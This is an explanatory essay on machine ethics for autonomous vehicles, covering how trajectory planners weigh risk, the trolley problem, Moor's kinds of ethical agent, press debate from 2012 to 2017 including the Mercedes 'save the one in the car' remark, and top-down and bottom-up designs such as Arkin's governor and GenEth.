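# Machine ethics for autonomous vehicles making life-and-death decisions

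## What a driverless vehicle decides, and the terms of the debate

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle that drives itself without a human watching the road, at least in some areas or conditions. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) indicates the scale one American robotaxi company has reached. People sometimes die on the roads, and the software in such a vehicle helps determine how much risk each person faces.

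Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines act morally, as distinct from the ethics of how people use them. For vehicles, the central question is whether the software needs moral reasoning, which means deciding by weighing moral considerations, or whether the vehicle only needs to behave in a way people find acceptable. Philosophers, engineers, lawmakers and journalists disagree about this, partly over morals, but a fair amount of the disagreement is about what the software actually does.

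### From sensor data to a path

An autonomous vehicle usually carries several kinds of sensor because each kind misses some things. On Waymo's cars, lidar (a laser scanner) measures the shape and distance of objects, cameras read street signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar tracks speed and works in heavy rain, fog or dust. A stored high-definition map adds what the company already knows about the street. Software combines these inputs into a list of objects, with the position, speed and class (such as car, cyclist or pedestrian) of each, and then predicts where each one will go.

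The next step belongs to the trajectory planner, the software that compares possible paths for the next few seconds and selects one. To compare them it needs a cost function, a formula that scores each path, where a lower score is better. A common form, which *Optimization-based lane-changing trajectory planning in mixed traffic* (2026) sets out, is a weighted sum:

total cost = w₁ × danger + w₂ × discomfort + w₃ × lost time

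The weights are positive numbers that engineers choose. They fix how much danger the planner will trade for a smoother or quicker ride.

*Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) describes a research planner of the same name that combines two existing planners, one that follows hand-written rules and one that learned from driving data. The rule-based planner generates 15 candidate paths by pairing five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, with three positions: the lane's centre line, a metre to its left and a metre to its right. It simulates the car's movement along each path, assuming that all other road users keep their current velocity, and proposes the best one. The learned planner proposes a path of its own.

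Mosaic then checks both proposals and discards any on which it predicts an at-fault collision, one for which the vehicle would be to blame, within two seconds. What survives gets a score between 0 and 1. (Here a higher score is better; the cost is the same number with a minus sign.)

score = collision × drivable area × direction × progress gate × performance

Because the terms are multiplied, a zero for collision, leaving the drivable area or driving against traffic makes the whole score zero, however comfortable the ride. The performance term is a weighted average of time to collision (weight 7), progress along the route (5) and comfort (2). If neither proposal passes the check, the vehicle brakes in a straight line at 8 metres per second squared, about twice what the test benchmark treats as comfortable. In simulation, either planner alone had 25 at-fault collisions, and the shared check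 and harder braking together reduced that to 16.

Waymo's own system relies more on learning. The company's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model that turns sensor data into objects, predictions and trajectories. Part of its training takes place in a simulator, where it receives rewards or penalties for its actions. A separate onboard layer checks each path before the car follows it. Engineers who build a planner this way may set fewer weights by hand, but they still decide which actions to penalize.

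Waymo also uses a vision-language model, which interprets images using general knowledge, for unusual scenes. If a vehicle ahead is on fire, the model can prompt the car to turn around even if the lane beside the fire is clear. Waymo considers such models too slow for real-time control, so any deliberation they supply has to come before an emergency.

### Where a value judgement can enter

Ethical choices enter most obviously through the weights. Suppose Mosaic must choose between two paths with invented sub-scores. The cautious path gets 1.0 for time to collision, 0.7 for progress and 0.6 for comfort, and the brisk path gets 0.7, 1.0 and 1.0. With the published weights, the brisk path wins, 0.850 to 0.836. If the engineers raise the weight on time to collision from 7 to 8, the cautious path wins, 0.847 to 0.840. The choice between 7 and 8 therefore affects how close the vehicle will come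 to other people to shorten a trip, even though nobody wrote a moral principle into the formula.

Someone other than an engineer can make that choice. In *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a language model resets the weights, which are whole numbers from 0 to 10, to suit an objective the user states in ordinary words. The model is instructed to explain the changes without mentioning weights or costs. If safety is among the adjustable terms, a passenger could change its weight without seeing a number.

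A driverless vehicle's planner needs to classify objects to predict their movement, since a pedestrian can turn on the spot and a van can't. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (2026) is a study of how uncertainty about an object's class affects the plan. Classes can also matter morally. Engineers who want the car to leave more room for cyclists than for vans must decide what it should do when the software gives only a 60% probability that a shape is a cyclist.

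Leaving classes out also has consequences. Mosaic's collision score depends on how much of the car's own outline the other object overlaps. A pedestrian covers perhaps a twentieth of that outline, so under the published formula hitting one lowers the score by about 0.05, while a full overlap with a lorry lowers it to zero. The formula therefore scores hitting the lorry as much worse, which probably nobody intended. This matters only for later collisions, because the earlier check rejects any at-fault collision in the first two seconds, whatever the car would hit.

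Choices about speed and clearance raise the same issue constantly in ordinary driving. bidt, a Bavarian institute for research on digital transformation, gives the example of a vehicle moving closer to a cyclist, which makes a collision more probable and increases the expected injury to the cyclist. In this debate, risk means the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity, for a given person and manoeuvre, so the cyclist's risk has gone up. Giving the cyclist more room may bring the vehicle nearer to oncoming traffic and move some of the risk to other people. Human drivers make these adjustments by instinct, but a manufacturer has to settle them in advance, and the same settings then govern every similarly programmed vehicle.

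### Driver assistance and autonomy

The debate concerns vehicles in which software does all the driving. With driver assistance, software steers and brakes, but a human driver remains responsible for watching the road. The usual measure of automation is a six-level scale, from 0 to 5, maintained by the engineering body SAE International.

Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. At Level 3 the system drives, but a person must take over when it issues a request. At Level 4 it can drive without such a person, but only in a limited area or set of conditions, and at Level 5 it would drive anywhere. From Level 3 upwards the system performs the complete driving task, and SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) counts crash avoidance as part of the system's function. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) reports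 that the 2021 revision was partly meant to make clear that Levels 0 to 2 are not autonomous.

Waymo's robotaxis are at Level 4. Regulators also use the scale. TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026) reports the final text of China's first compulsory national safety standard for Levels 3 and 4. When a Level 2 car hits someone, much of the inquiry is about what the human driver was doing, but at Level 4 there is no driver, so attention shifts to the planner and the people who built it.

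### The trolley problem

The thought experiment most people associate with this subject predates driverless vehicles. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track to another. Five men are working on the first track and one on the second. Foot compared this with the case of a judge who can save five hostages from a mob only by having an innocent man executed. In both cases one death would save five people, yet most people think the driver should steer towards the one man and would be appalled if the judge had the innocent man executed.

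Foot's explanation was that the driver will injure somebody either way. Two negative duties (duties not to harm) conflict, so the driver should do the least injury possible. The judge, however, would have to break a negative duty to fulfil a positive one (the duty to bring aid), and negative duties are generally stricter.

Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, found a case that Foot's account does not cover. A bystander sees the runaway trolley and can throw a switch to divert it from five people onto one man. Doing nothing would only let the five die, while diverting the trolley would kill the one, so on Foot's account diverting it should be wrong. Thomson thought it permissible. But a surgeon may not cut up a healthy patient to supply organs to five others, and nobody may push a heavy man off a footbridge to stop the trolley with his body.

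Thomson proposed that one may redirect an existing threat from more people to fewer, so long as the means of doing so do not themselves infringe anyone's rights. She argued against another explanation, that the surgeon uses a person as a mere means and the bystander doesn't, by describing a looping track. On this track, the trolley would come round to the five if the one man's body did not stop it, yet diverting it still seemed permissible to her.

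The trolley problem is a family of thought experiments about when it is permissible to cause one death to prevent several. Lillehammer, in *The Trolley Problem*, a Cambridge collection with the same title as Thomson's article, stresses that the puzzle needs two cases with equal harms and opposite verdicts, not just a single tragic choice. He also notes that Thomson later changed her mind and denied that the bystander may throw the switch.

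In trolley cases, the outcomes are fixed in advance. Foot remarked that in real life it would hardly ever be certain that the man on the track would die, since he might find a foothold on the side of the tunnel. People disagree about whether such cases bear on driving.

### Four kinds of ethical agent

Researchers in machine ethics describe their goals in terms that come from the philosopher James Moor. His *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* begins with ethical-impact agents, whose actions have ethical consequences whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch is an ethical-impact agent if it helps its owner get to appointments on time. Any driverless taxi is one too, since it may take a patient to hospital or block an ambulance.

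An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually as safety features. Moor's example is the cockpit device that warns pilots when the ground is near. Automatic emergency braking and Mosaic's collision check are the equivalents on the road.

An explicit ethical agent identifies and processes ethical information about many kinds of situation, and can resolve conflicts between principles reasonably. Moor describes it as acting from ethics, not merely according to ethics. Such a vehicle might estimate the danger to each person nearby, apply a general principle about how to distribute that danger, and give the principle as the reason for its manoeuvre. A full ethical agent, such as an ordinary human driver, can do this too, and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will.

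Moor thought full ethical agents were too ambitious a target, at least for now, and implicit ones not ambitious enough, so he made explicit agents the target. *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007), an earlier version of the argument, concedes that the difference between implicit and explicit may sometimes be only a matter of degree. Driverless vehicles are clearly in that grey area. If engineers give injury to a pedestrian a heavy weight in the cost function, the weight expresses a moral judgement, but the engineers made that judgement and the software does a sum. People in this debate disagree about whether doing the sum could ever amount to moral reasoning.

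### A forced choice in numbers

A forced choice is a situation in which every available manoeuvre puts someone at serious risk. In a hypothetical example, an autonomous vehicle carrying one passenger rounds a bend and cannot stop in time to avoid two pedestrians in the road. There is a barrier on one side and a pavement with one bystander on the other.

The table gives each person's probability of death. Death is the only harm in the example and counts the same for everyone, so each probability can stand for that person's risk.

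| Option | Each of the two pedestrians | Passenger | Bystander | Total risk | Greatest individual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: brake in lane | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| B: steer into the barrier | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C: mount the pavement | 0 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

Harm minimisation means choosing the manoeuvre with the lowest total expected harm, whoever suffers it. Adding up the risks in each row, counting both pedestrians, gives C the lowest total, at 0.42 expected deaths. Maximin means choosing the manoeuvre that leaves the worst-off person as well off as possible. Only the largest individual risk in each row matters, so maximin favours A, where no one's risk exceeds 0.30.

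Someone might instead hold that the person who chose to ride should bear the danger the ride creates. Under that rule, only the risks to people outside the vehicle count against an option. These risks are 0.60 for A, zero for B and 0.40 for C, so the vehicle should choose B and steer into the barrier, with an even chance of killing its passenger.

Thomson considered a rule similar to this last one, under which track workmen accept the risk of runaway trolleys when they take the job. She did not find it attractive, because the workmen never agree to be run down to save people on another track, and because diverting the trolley would seem just as permissible if all six people were young children. A taxi passenger could also object that they never agreed to be killed to save others.

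Small changes to the figures bring harm minimisation and maximin back into agreement. With one pedestrian in the road, A's total falls to 0.31 and both rules favour braking. They also favour braking with two pedestrians if the software estimates the risk to each at 0.20, because A's total is then 0.41, just under C's 0.42. A real vehicle's estimates would probably be at least that rough. Mosaic, as published, would brake hard in a straight line, which is option A, if both of its proposed paths failed the collision check. It would not compare one person's risk with another's.

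## How the press raised the question, 2012 to 2017

Driverless cars entered public discussion of machine ethics alongside military robots. In June 2012 The Economist devoted its cover and an unsigned editorial to "Morals and the machine". Its editors expected autonomous machines to end up making life-or-death decisions in unpredictable situations, and so "assuming—or at least appearing to assume—moral agency" (quoted in Telos Press' *Ethical Robots?*).

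The editorial asked about three machines, and the philosophy blog post *On the ethics of robots* (2012) reproduces the questions. It asked whether a drone should fire on a house where a target is hiding if civilians may be inside too, and whether a rescue robot should tell people the truth about a disaster if the truth might cause a panic. It also asked whether a driverless car should swerve to avoid pedestrians if it would then hit other vehicles or endanger its occupants, a case in which nobody is certain to die.

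The Economist made three proposals. First, it wanted laws to settle whether the designer, programmer, manufacturer or operator is at fault when an autonomous machine does harm. Machines would therefore have to keep logs detailed enough to explain their decisions, which might rule out neural networks because they learn from examples instead of following written rules. Second, it wanted robots to make ethical judgements that seem right to most people. Third, it wanted engineers, ethicists, lawyers and policymakers to work together. *Robot ethics*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, highlights the editorial's suggestion that ethicists might understand their field better by trying to teach it to machines.

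The industry nevertheless adopted neural networks, and Waymo's driving software now relies heavily on them. A log from such a system can record what the sensors detected and which path the planner chose, which helps to assign fault, but it explains less than a list of rules would.

BioEdge's *Work for unemployed bioethicists?* doubted that anyone could agree on an ethics for robots when bioethicists had not yet agreed on standards for their own field. The Economist had asked only for judgements that most people could accept, which requires somewhat less agreement because people can accept a judgement without agreeing on the principle behind it.

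### The school bus on the bridge

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, made the self-driving car his main example in "Moral Machines", an essay for The New Yorker's website in November 2012. He predicted that within two or three decades automated driving would be so much safer than human driving that it would be immoral, and perhaps illegal, to drive your own car, and that machines would then need ethical systems. The Week's *Can computer programmers account for morality?* pointed out that California, Florida and Nevada had already legalised self-driving cars.

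Marcus asked readers to imagine their car crossing a bridge at fifty miles an hour when a school bus carrying forty children strays into its path. Should the car swerve, possibly risking its owner's life, or keep going and put all forty children at risk?

Marcus wrote of risk on both sides, but some people who retold his story presented death as the expected outcome. In *Moral Machines--From Whose Point of View* (2012), a post on a philosophers' blog, the car either flies off the bridge, with the expectation that "you will die", or hits the bus fast enough to kill many children while an airbag protects you. *Moral code*, another blogger's response, replaces the bus with three children whom a scuffle has pushed into the road, and gives the car a fraction of a second to choose. A commenter on Slashdot's *How Do We Program Moral Machines?* (2012) objected that a bus is big and the impact would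 barely affect it, then asked why anyone would buy a machine that would choose to let its owner die.

The remark about the impact matters more than its tone suggests, because the choice that minimises harm depends on how likely the impact is to kill each child. Suppose, with invented figures, that swerving gives the owner a 90% chance of dying and that braking hard endangers only the forty children. If each child then has a 1% chance of dying, braking causes 0.4 expected deaths and swerving causes 0.9, so harm minimisation favours braking. If each child's chance is 3%, braking causes 1.2 expected deaths and harm minimisation favours swerving. The software would have to estimate that difference of two percentage points before the impact. A version of the scenario in which the deaths are certain removes that problem, and it also leaves out the bus driver, who might brake too.

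Marcus then discussed robot soldiers. Human Rights Watch had just called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Marcus thought a ban was unrealistic because the Pentagon had invested heavily in such machines and few parents would send their children into combat if robots could go instead. He concluded that people needed a way to teach machines ethics, but that almost nobody knew how.

### Asimov's laws

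Journalists writing about robot ethics commonly started from science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws, and Marcus did too. Under these laws, a robot must not injure a human, or let one come to harm by doing nothing. It must obey people unless that would break the first law, and it must protect itself unless that would break either of the first two. According to an article in Scientific American, the laws date from a 1942 short story, and Asimov himself showed how unsuitable they were. In *The Bicentennial Man* (1976), bullies order a robot to dismantle himself. He has to obey, and he cannot resist without harming them.

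Marcus had three objections. Nobody could program the laws, because no machine understood an idea as abstract as harm or could foresee all the consequences of its actions. The laws were also too strict, since most people would want a robotic sniper to stop a hostage-taker. And if robots ever became self-aware, laws that treat them as slaves might be unfair to them.

The technical objection is weaker now that a model like Waymo's can recognise a burning vehicle as a danger. Better software would not remove a simpler problem for driving. When every option harms someone, Asimov's first law rules them all out, because it forbids both causing harm and allowing it through inaction. The law ranks people above the car but provides no way to choose between one person and another.

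Marcus argued that machines should be capable of moral progress beyond the ideas of the early twenty-first century, not just follow a better set of laws, because human ethics was unfinished and past codes had permitted slavery and segregation. This is more ambitious than the explicit ethical agent Moor had proposed, since a machine that improved on its makers' morals would have to be able to reject some of the principles they gave it. The school bus case does not require that ability, because a planner with a cost function could settle it by arithmetic once somebody had chosen the weights.

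### Early dissent

John Pavlus replied to Marcus in MIT Technology Review, in a piece quoted in Experientia's *Morality, the next frontier in human-computer interaction*. He thought the real problems would be practical ones of product and interface design, within the usual limits of politics and economics. He expected designers, lawyers and consumers, rather than philosophers and academics, to decide what passed for a moral machine. Pavlus mentioned the "grand techno-ethical abstractions" of the Singularity Institute, a group concerned with superhuman AI. Marcus's essay had linked to one of the institute's papers, though *[LINK] "Moral Machines" article in the New Yorker links to SI paper*, a LessWrong post, noted that the essay was mainly about cars and soldiers.

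This was a plausible forecast of who would hold the power, but the designers still had the same choice to make, and some people did not trust them with it. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, said in *Give your car a conscience* that "we definitely can't leave it up to manufacturers to do what they want".

*The Conscience of a Machine* called Marcus's case a variation on the trolley problem and suggested that it was anthropomorphic to say that the car's computer decides anything.

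The writer Robert Newman rejected machine ethics altogether. In *Can Robots Be Ethical?*, published in the magazine Philosophy Now, he discussed driverless cars alongside autonomous weapons and mocked the sort of list a programmer would face: hit one person to avoid two, two to avoid four, four to avoid a lorry full of hazardous chemicals. In an excerpt that a psychology blog posted in April 2017, he called it unethical to delegate ethics to robots, partly because no program could process all the contingencies of even the simplest jury trial. But courts have weeks to consider a case, and a human driver in an emergency cannot process all the contingencies either, so his argument is a clearer objection to letting robots judge people than to letting them drive.

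### From hard choices to cars that kill

Lin wrote several of the magazine articles that continued the discussion. Magazine writers were already asking how autonomous cars should distribute deaths when he rode in a Google car for Wired's *The Ethics Of Saving Lives With Autonomous Cars Are Far Murkier* (2013). The car prompted its human driver to take back the wheel because that model could not merge lanes.

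*The Ethics of Autonomous Cars* (Lin, 2013), an article in The Atlantic, still covered a wide range of questions. Lin started with a branch sticking out into the road. A human driver would steer around it, while a car that would not cross a double yellow line might stop dead and cause a crash behind it. He asked whether a public bus owes its passengers the loyalty an owner might expect from a private car, how insurers would price the risk, and whether other drivers would cut in front of robot cars because they knew the cars would brake. He also described the trolley problem and asked whether it is better to save an adult or a child. He wrote that robot ethics had so far focused mostly on military drones.

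Lin expected readers to object that a car would almost never face a trolley case. He answered that programmers must still tell the car what to do in the full range of foreseeable situations. People may forgive a driver's bad reflex, but programmers have time to get the decision right and so bear more responsibility. The abstract of Lin's *Ethics and Autonomous Cars* makes the point without a trolley case, stating that any design that would strike one object in preference to another needs a value judgement.

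In *Moral code* the car has a fraction of a second to choose, whereas for Lin someone has chosen months earlier, at a desk. Chris Gerdes, then chief technology officer of the US Department of Transportation, made a similar point in the World Economic Forum's *How self-driving cars can crash ethically* (2016), that automation shifts error from the driver to the programmer. Lin added there that a programmed collision is a premeditated one, and that the law on it was untested. But if a car's planner learns from data, its engineers may never consider the particular crash, so it is less clear that a programmer chooses the victim in advance. Lin acknowledged some of this difficulty in *Self-Driving Cars Will Teach Themselves to Save Lives*, where he contrasted Go, in which everyone knows what counts as winning, with ethics, which has no agreed goal.

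Lin used a more pointed example in his May 2014 Wired article, "The Robot Car of Tomorrow May Just be Programmed to Hit You", which imagined a car that must hit either a Volvo sport utility vehicle or a Mini Cooper. A car programmed to minimise harm to others would presumably choose the Volvo, which protects its occupants better. By the same logic, it would hit a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without, and so penalise people for taking care. According to Stanford CIS's *You or the pedestrian*, Lin compared this with a weapon's targeting algorithm.

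Robohub's *Autonomous car poll* (2014) put Lin's cases to its readers. Only 2% would hit the helmeted rider and 10% the unhelmeted one; 45% wanted the car only to brake, and 30% said it should not be able to detect helmets. But when the poll asked for a general rule, 52% favoured minimising overall harm to pedestrians and passengers by spreading it out. The respondents were readers of a robotics website who chose to answer, so the percentages are weak evidence of what the public thinks. They do suggest that people may accept harm minimisation as a rule but dislike its effect on a particular motorcyclist.

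In August 2014, Lin's *Here's a terrible idea* discussed the ethics setting, a parameter that determines how a vehicle weighs its occupants against others. If customers chose the setting, one might have the car value his own life above all others, while another might have it minimise total harm. Lin warned that if the manufacturer escaped blame, the user could be left solely responsible. The Economist had listed four parties who might be at fault, but by then the argument was often about which one person had picked the victim. Commenters on Slashdot's *Selectable Ethics For Robotic Cars* thought the premise was wrong. One wrote that a car does not have to identify everything around it, only avoid hitting it, which is far easier to program.

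Headlines, meanwhile, cast the reader as the victim. In May 2014, juv3nal (2014) shared an article titled "The Mathematics of Murder: Should a Robot Sacrifice Your Life to Save Two?" on the discussion site MetaFilter, where the first quibble in the replies was that "murder" was the wrong word. Yahoo Tech published *Your car may be programmed to kill you* (2014) that November, and Techdirt followed with *Should Your Self-Driving Car Be Programmed To Kill You* (2015).

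The best-known version of the question was MIT Technology Review's *Why Self-Driving Cars Must Be Programmed to Kill* (2015). It describes a car that is heading for ten people and cannot stop, but can steer into a wall, which will kill its occupant. The "must" in the headline is justified only because the scenario makes death certain either way.

The article was more careful than its headline. It reported a study in which Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues put such dilemmas to several hundred online workers, a forerunner of the surveys published in Science in 2016. Participants generally approved of cars that minimise deaths, but wanted other people to ride in them. The article pointed out that if buyers are put off by cars that would sacrifice their passengers, more people will die in ordinary cars. It also quoted the researchers' question about a car that avoids a motorcycle by swerving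 into a wall, which, unlike the headline case, involves probabilities, because the passenger would be more likely to survive than the rider.

Readers made the same correction. In the MetaFilter thread *BEEP BEEP MURDER* (2015), one suggested that the real question was whether software should ever increase the risk to the people in the car in pursuit of some other goal. *Similar Ethical Dilemmas for Autonomous Weapon Systems and Autonomous Self-Driving Cars* (2015), by the law professors Anderson and Waxman, again discussed weapons alongside cars. It noted that tort law, which governs compensation for injuries, does not require a human driver to steer into a wall and probably die to save children, but a programmer could make that choice for the occupant in advance. Its version of the dilemma has a school bus in front of the wall instead of MIT Technology Review's ten pedestrians, so Marcus's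 bus had by then merged with the newer story.

### The Mercedes remark

In October 2016, Mercedes-Benz appeared to answer the question. Taylor (2016), in *Save the driver, says Benz*, reported from the Paris motor show that the company would program its future Level 4 cars to save their occupants. He quoted Christoph von Hugo, its manager of driver assistance and active safety: "Save the one in the car."

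Von Hugo reasoned that if you sacrificed the car, you would not know what happened next to the people you had saved, so you should save the ones you know you can save. He at least dropped the assumption that everyone knows the outcomes. But a more certain benefit is not always a larger one, because occupants have belts and airbags and may well survive a crash into a barrier at a speed that would kill a pedestrian.

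He also said that 99% of the engineering work went into preventing such situations, and that they would arise much less often than people believed. Those remarks spread less widely. Car and Driver, an American magazine, ran the story on 7 October. WGBH's *Carmakers question the future of the automobile, the driver and the industry* (2016) repeated it on public radio's website on 13 October, and Morris (2016) covered it for Fortune two days later in *Mercedes-Benz's Self-Driving Cars Would Choose Passenger Lives Over Bystanders*.

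Daimler, the parent company of Mercedes, then disowned the remark in a statement printed in Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians*. Daimler said that its programmers and its software had no right to judge what one person's life is worth against another's, and that German law forbids choosing one person over another. It said it had made no decision in favour of occupants, and would follow the law and "what is deemed to be socially acceptable". It also said the press had misquoted its manager, and a spokesman told Jalopnik that some of the manager's words were missing.

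The evidence on whether von Hugo was misquoted is mixed. Auto Express' *Mercedes autonomous cars will protect occupants before pedestrians* carries almost identical quotations. But WGBH names Michael Taylor as Car and Driver's reporter, and he also wrote the earliest article, so the matching versions probably come from a single interview. The claim that all future cars would put occupants first is the reporters' paraphrase, while von Hugo's quoted words apply only if you know you can save at least one person. Even so, "save the one in the car" is hard to read as neutral, and Jalopnik had no transcript to settle the question.

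Daimler's position also left open what the car would do in a forced choice. Its engineers might refuse to weigh lives, but the car would still have to brake or steer, and either would put some people at more risk than others. Jalopnik saw a commercial reason for the vagueness. If Mercedes protected occupants, the public would picture rich people's cars running down poorer pedestrians, and if it protected pedestrians, customers would ask why they should buy a car that might kill them.

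Fortune added the company's denial to its story on 20 October but kept the headline. The next day a research blog posted Utrecht University's *Self-driving Mercedes will be programmed to sacrifice pedestrians to save its passenger(s)* (2016), which told buyers they would be making a moral choice and did not mention the denial. In 2019 Meredith Broussard's *The trolley problem* still quoted von Hugo as an example of how engineers answer the dilemma.

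## The case for giving the vehicle moral reasoning, and three ways to build it

Journalists and their readers mostly argued about what a car should do in a particular dilemma. Researchers in machine ethics had a more general worry, which was that nobody could list the dilemmas in advance. At its strongest, their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An autonomous vehicle will meet situations that its designers did not foresee.
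2. In some of those situations the right manoeuvre depends on moral considerations, such as whom it would endanger and how badly.
3. No human can intervene in time.
4. So the capacity to weigh those considerations must be in the vehicle.

In *The Conscience Of The Machine*, an editorial for the magazine Philosophy Now, Wallach wrote that designers cannot always predict how their systems will act in new circumstances, so safety requires computers and robots to become moral reasoners as the technology advances. When designers can foresee every situation, they can build in the right responses, which Wallach called operational morality. Otherwise, the machine needs functional morality, which means it processes moral considerations itself when it selects an action.

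Wallach and the philosopher Colin Allen made the longer case in their book *Moral Machines* (2009). *Machine Ethics*, by Winfield, Michael and colleagues, quotes their argument that trust in a machine working away from its owners "goes beyond traditional product safety". They wrote that to minimise harm, the machine must register the possible harmful consequences of its actions and choose accordingly, even if words like "knowledge" apply to it only as metaphors. In a later essay, *The Future of Moral Machines*, Allen doubted that machines capable of following moral principles were close, but he still thought the question urgent because machines with little human oversight were moving into the spaces people occupy.

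Noah Goodall, a transportation researcher, applied the argument to crashes in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2014). He expected automated vehicles to crash occasionally even when every sensor and algorithm worked perfectly. If no human could take over in time, a computer would choose the vehicle's path before impact, and some of those choices would have a moral component. But Goodall also concluded that there was no obvious way to encode complex human morals in software.

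The premises are fairly secure, but the inference from them is weaker. A trajectory planner with a cost function returns a path in every situation, even one nobody foresaw, but the path may be a bad one if the weights were chosen for ordinary traffic. The argument therefore supports moral reasoning over a better cost function only if there are moral considerations that fixed weights cannot capture.

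In Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*, computer scientist Michael Anderson and philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson argued that nobody could anticipate every decision a robot might face, so robots should apply general principles, which they could also cite if asked to justify their actions. They added that machines should not make autonomous decisions at all in the kinds of situations ethicists disagree about. A care robot can comply by waiting for a nurse, but a car travelling at fifty kilometres an hour cannot abstain. Its makers could respect the restriction only in advance, for example by not letting the car use roads or speeds that make such situations likely.

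Some philosophers deny that a machine could reason morally at all. Those who think it could have proposed three kinds of design.

### Top-down design

In a top-down design, engineers start from a moral theory or a set of rules and translate it into software. Suppose the rule is that the vehicle may never expose a pedestrian to more than a 1% risk of death to save time. The planner generates candidate paths, and the software estimates each pedestrian's risk on each path and deletes the paths that break the rule. The planner then chooses the remaining path that scores best. Software based on a theory such as harm minimisation instead ranks all the paths by total harm and deletes none.

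The roboticist Ronald Arkin designed a rule-based "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon itself, and it holds constraints taken from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. The governor blocks any attack that breaks a prohibition or fails to fulfil a positive obligation, such as a mission order. If an attack passes both tests, the governor looks for the weapon and aim that would do the least damage to civilians. Winfield and colleagues call this the earliest proposal for a practical ethical governor, and note that Arkin did not test it on real robots. He and others later put a governor in a healthcare robot, which could interrupt an adviser to warn that a patient had once reacted badly to a medicine.

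Mosaic's collision check, which discards paths before the planner scores them, is structured much like Arkin's governor. But Arkin's governor can always fall back on holding fire, while a moving car has no reliably harmless option. If a governor rejects every path in a forced choice, the car is left with its engineers' default, such as Mosaic's hard braking.

One advantage of rules is that engineers can check them. Winfield and colleagues describe a robot that Selmer Bringsjord's group built to guard a prisoner of war. The robot had to decide whether to respond to an attack with violence. It used a logic of forbidden, permitted and obligatory actions, which its makers could formally verify. Verification shows that the software follows its rules, but not that the rules are right or that the robot has perceived the situation correctly.

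A top-down vehicle must sense every fact its moral theory depends on. To minimise harm, it must estimate the risk to each person on each path, but the severity of an injury depends on facts that cameras and lidar capture poorly. Winfield and colleagues note, for example, that a frail elderly person is at greater risk than a fit one. They consider risk hard to perceive accurately even in a laboratory.

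Rules can also conflict, a difficulty the philosopher Jonathan Dancy pressed in a reply below Allen's essay. Dancy wrote that people can tell case by case whether someone has been negligent, but no general criteria settle the matter, which is why American law leaves it to the jury. He argued that a small change in a situation can change what is appropriate, and no rule determines when. Allen conceded much of this. He thought that principles such as maximising well-being were rules of thumb that point to what might matter, and that no higher principle could decide between them when they conflicted. If he is right, a purely top-down vehicle will sometimes be unable to choose between two good rules.

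### Bottom-up design

Bottom-up design starts from particular cases and has the machine infer the pattern. Some researchers take their cases from the public, through mass surveys or statistical searches of the web, while the Andersons take theirs from ethicists. (Their method is not purely bottom-up, because they decide beforehand that ethics consists of duties which can outweigh one another, a view they take from the philosopher W. D. Ross.)

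Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, applied the method to driver assistance, where software must decide whether to take control from a human driver. An ethicist scores each option on each duty, positive if the option satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. In case 1, there is an object ahead and the driver moves into a clear lane. In case 2, there is nothing ahead and the driver is drifting in and out of the lane.

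| Case and option | Prevent collision | Stay in lane | Respect driver's autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: take control | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1: leave the driver in control | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2: take control | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2: leave the driver in control | 1 | −1 | 1 |

In case 1, the ethicists chose to leave the driver in control. GenEth subtracts the worse option's scores from the better option's, which gives (0, 0, 2), and records the reverse, (0, 0, −2), as a comparison the principle must reject. It starts with a principle loose enough to accept both, then raises the minimum for each duty until the principle excludes the bad comparison. Only one minimum is needed here, so an option is preferable if it is no more than 1 point worse on the driver's autonomy.

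In case 2 the verdict is to take control, and the difference is (0, 2, −2). The existing principle rules out taking control because it is 2 points worse on autonomy. GenEth adds a second clause that also makes an option preferable if it is at least 1 point better on lane-keeping. It also tightens the original clause so that an option that is much worse on lane-keeping no longer qualifies. GenEth has now inferred from two verdicts that lane-keeping can override the driver's autonomy.

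The Andersons then used six cases and added duties to keep to the speed limit and to prevent imminent harm to people. The resulting principle has five clauses. An option is preferable if it is at least 1 point better on lane-keeping, on preventing collisions, or on preventing harm. It is also preferable if it is better on the speed limit and at most 1 point worse on preventing harm. Finally, it is preferable if it is at most 1 point worse on every other duty, however it scores on preventing collisions. Under this principle, the software would stop a driver who was speeding for no reason but not one who was speeding to a hospital.

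The principle fails on a seventh case that is easy to construct. A driver is staying in lane but is about to hit a pedestrian, and the car could take over and steer into an empty lane. Suppose that taking control scores 1 on collision, −1 on lane, −1 on autonomy and 1 on harm, and that leaving the driver in control scores the reverse. The principle then ranks taking control higher because it is 2 points better on collision, but also ranks leaving the driver in control higher because it is 2 points better on lane-keeping. If the ethicists added this case, the program would tighten the lane clause and remove the contradiction. But somebody would have to think of the case first, and the reason for wanting such a system was that designers cannot think of every case.

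The six cases also do not show that driving needs more than a cost function. Weights of 1 for collision, 2 for lane-keeping, 1 for autonomy, 1 for the speed limit and 3 for harm reproduce all six verdicts. They also favour taking control in the seventh case, though they were chosen with that case in view. The Andersons say they proved in earlier medical work that a weighted sum of duties cannot capture how the duties interact, but in these driving cases it can. The learned principle adds an explanation, because engineers can trace each clause back to the verdict that produced it.

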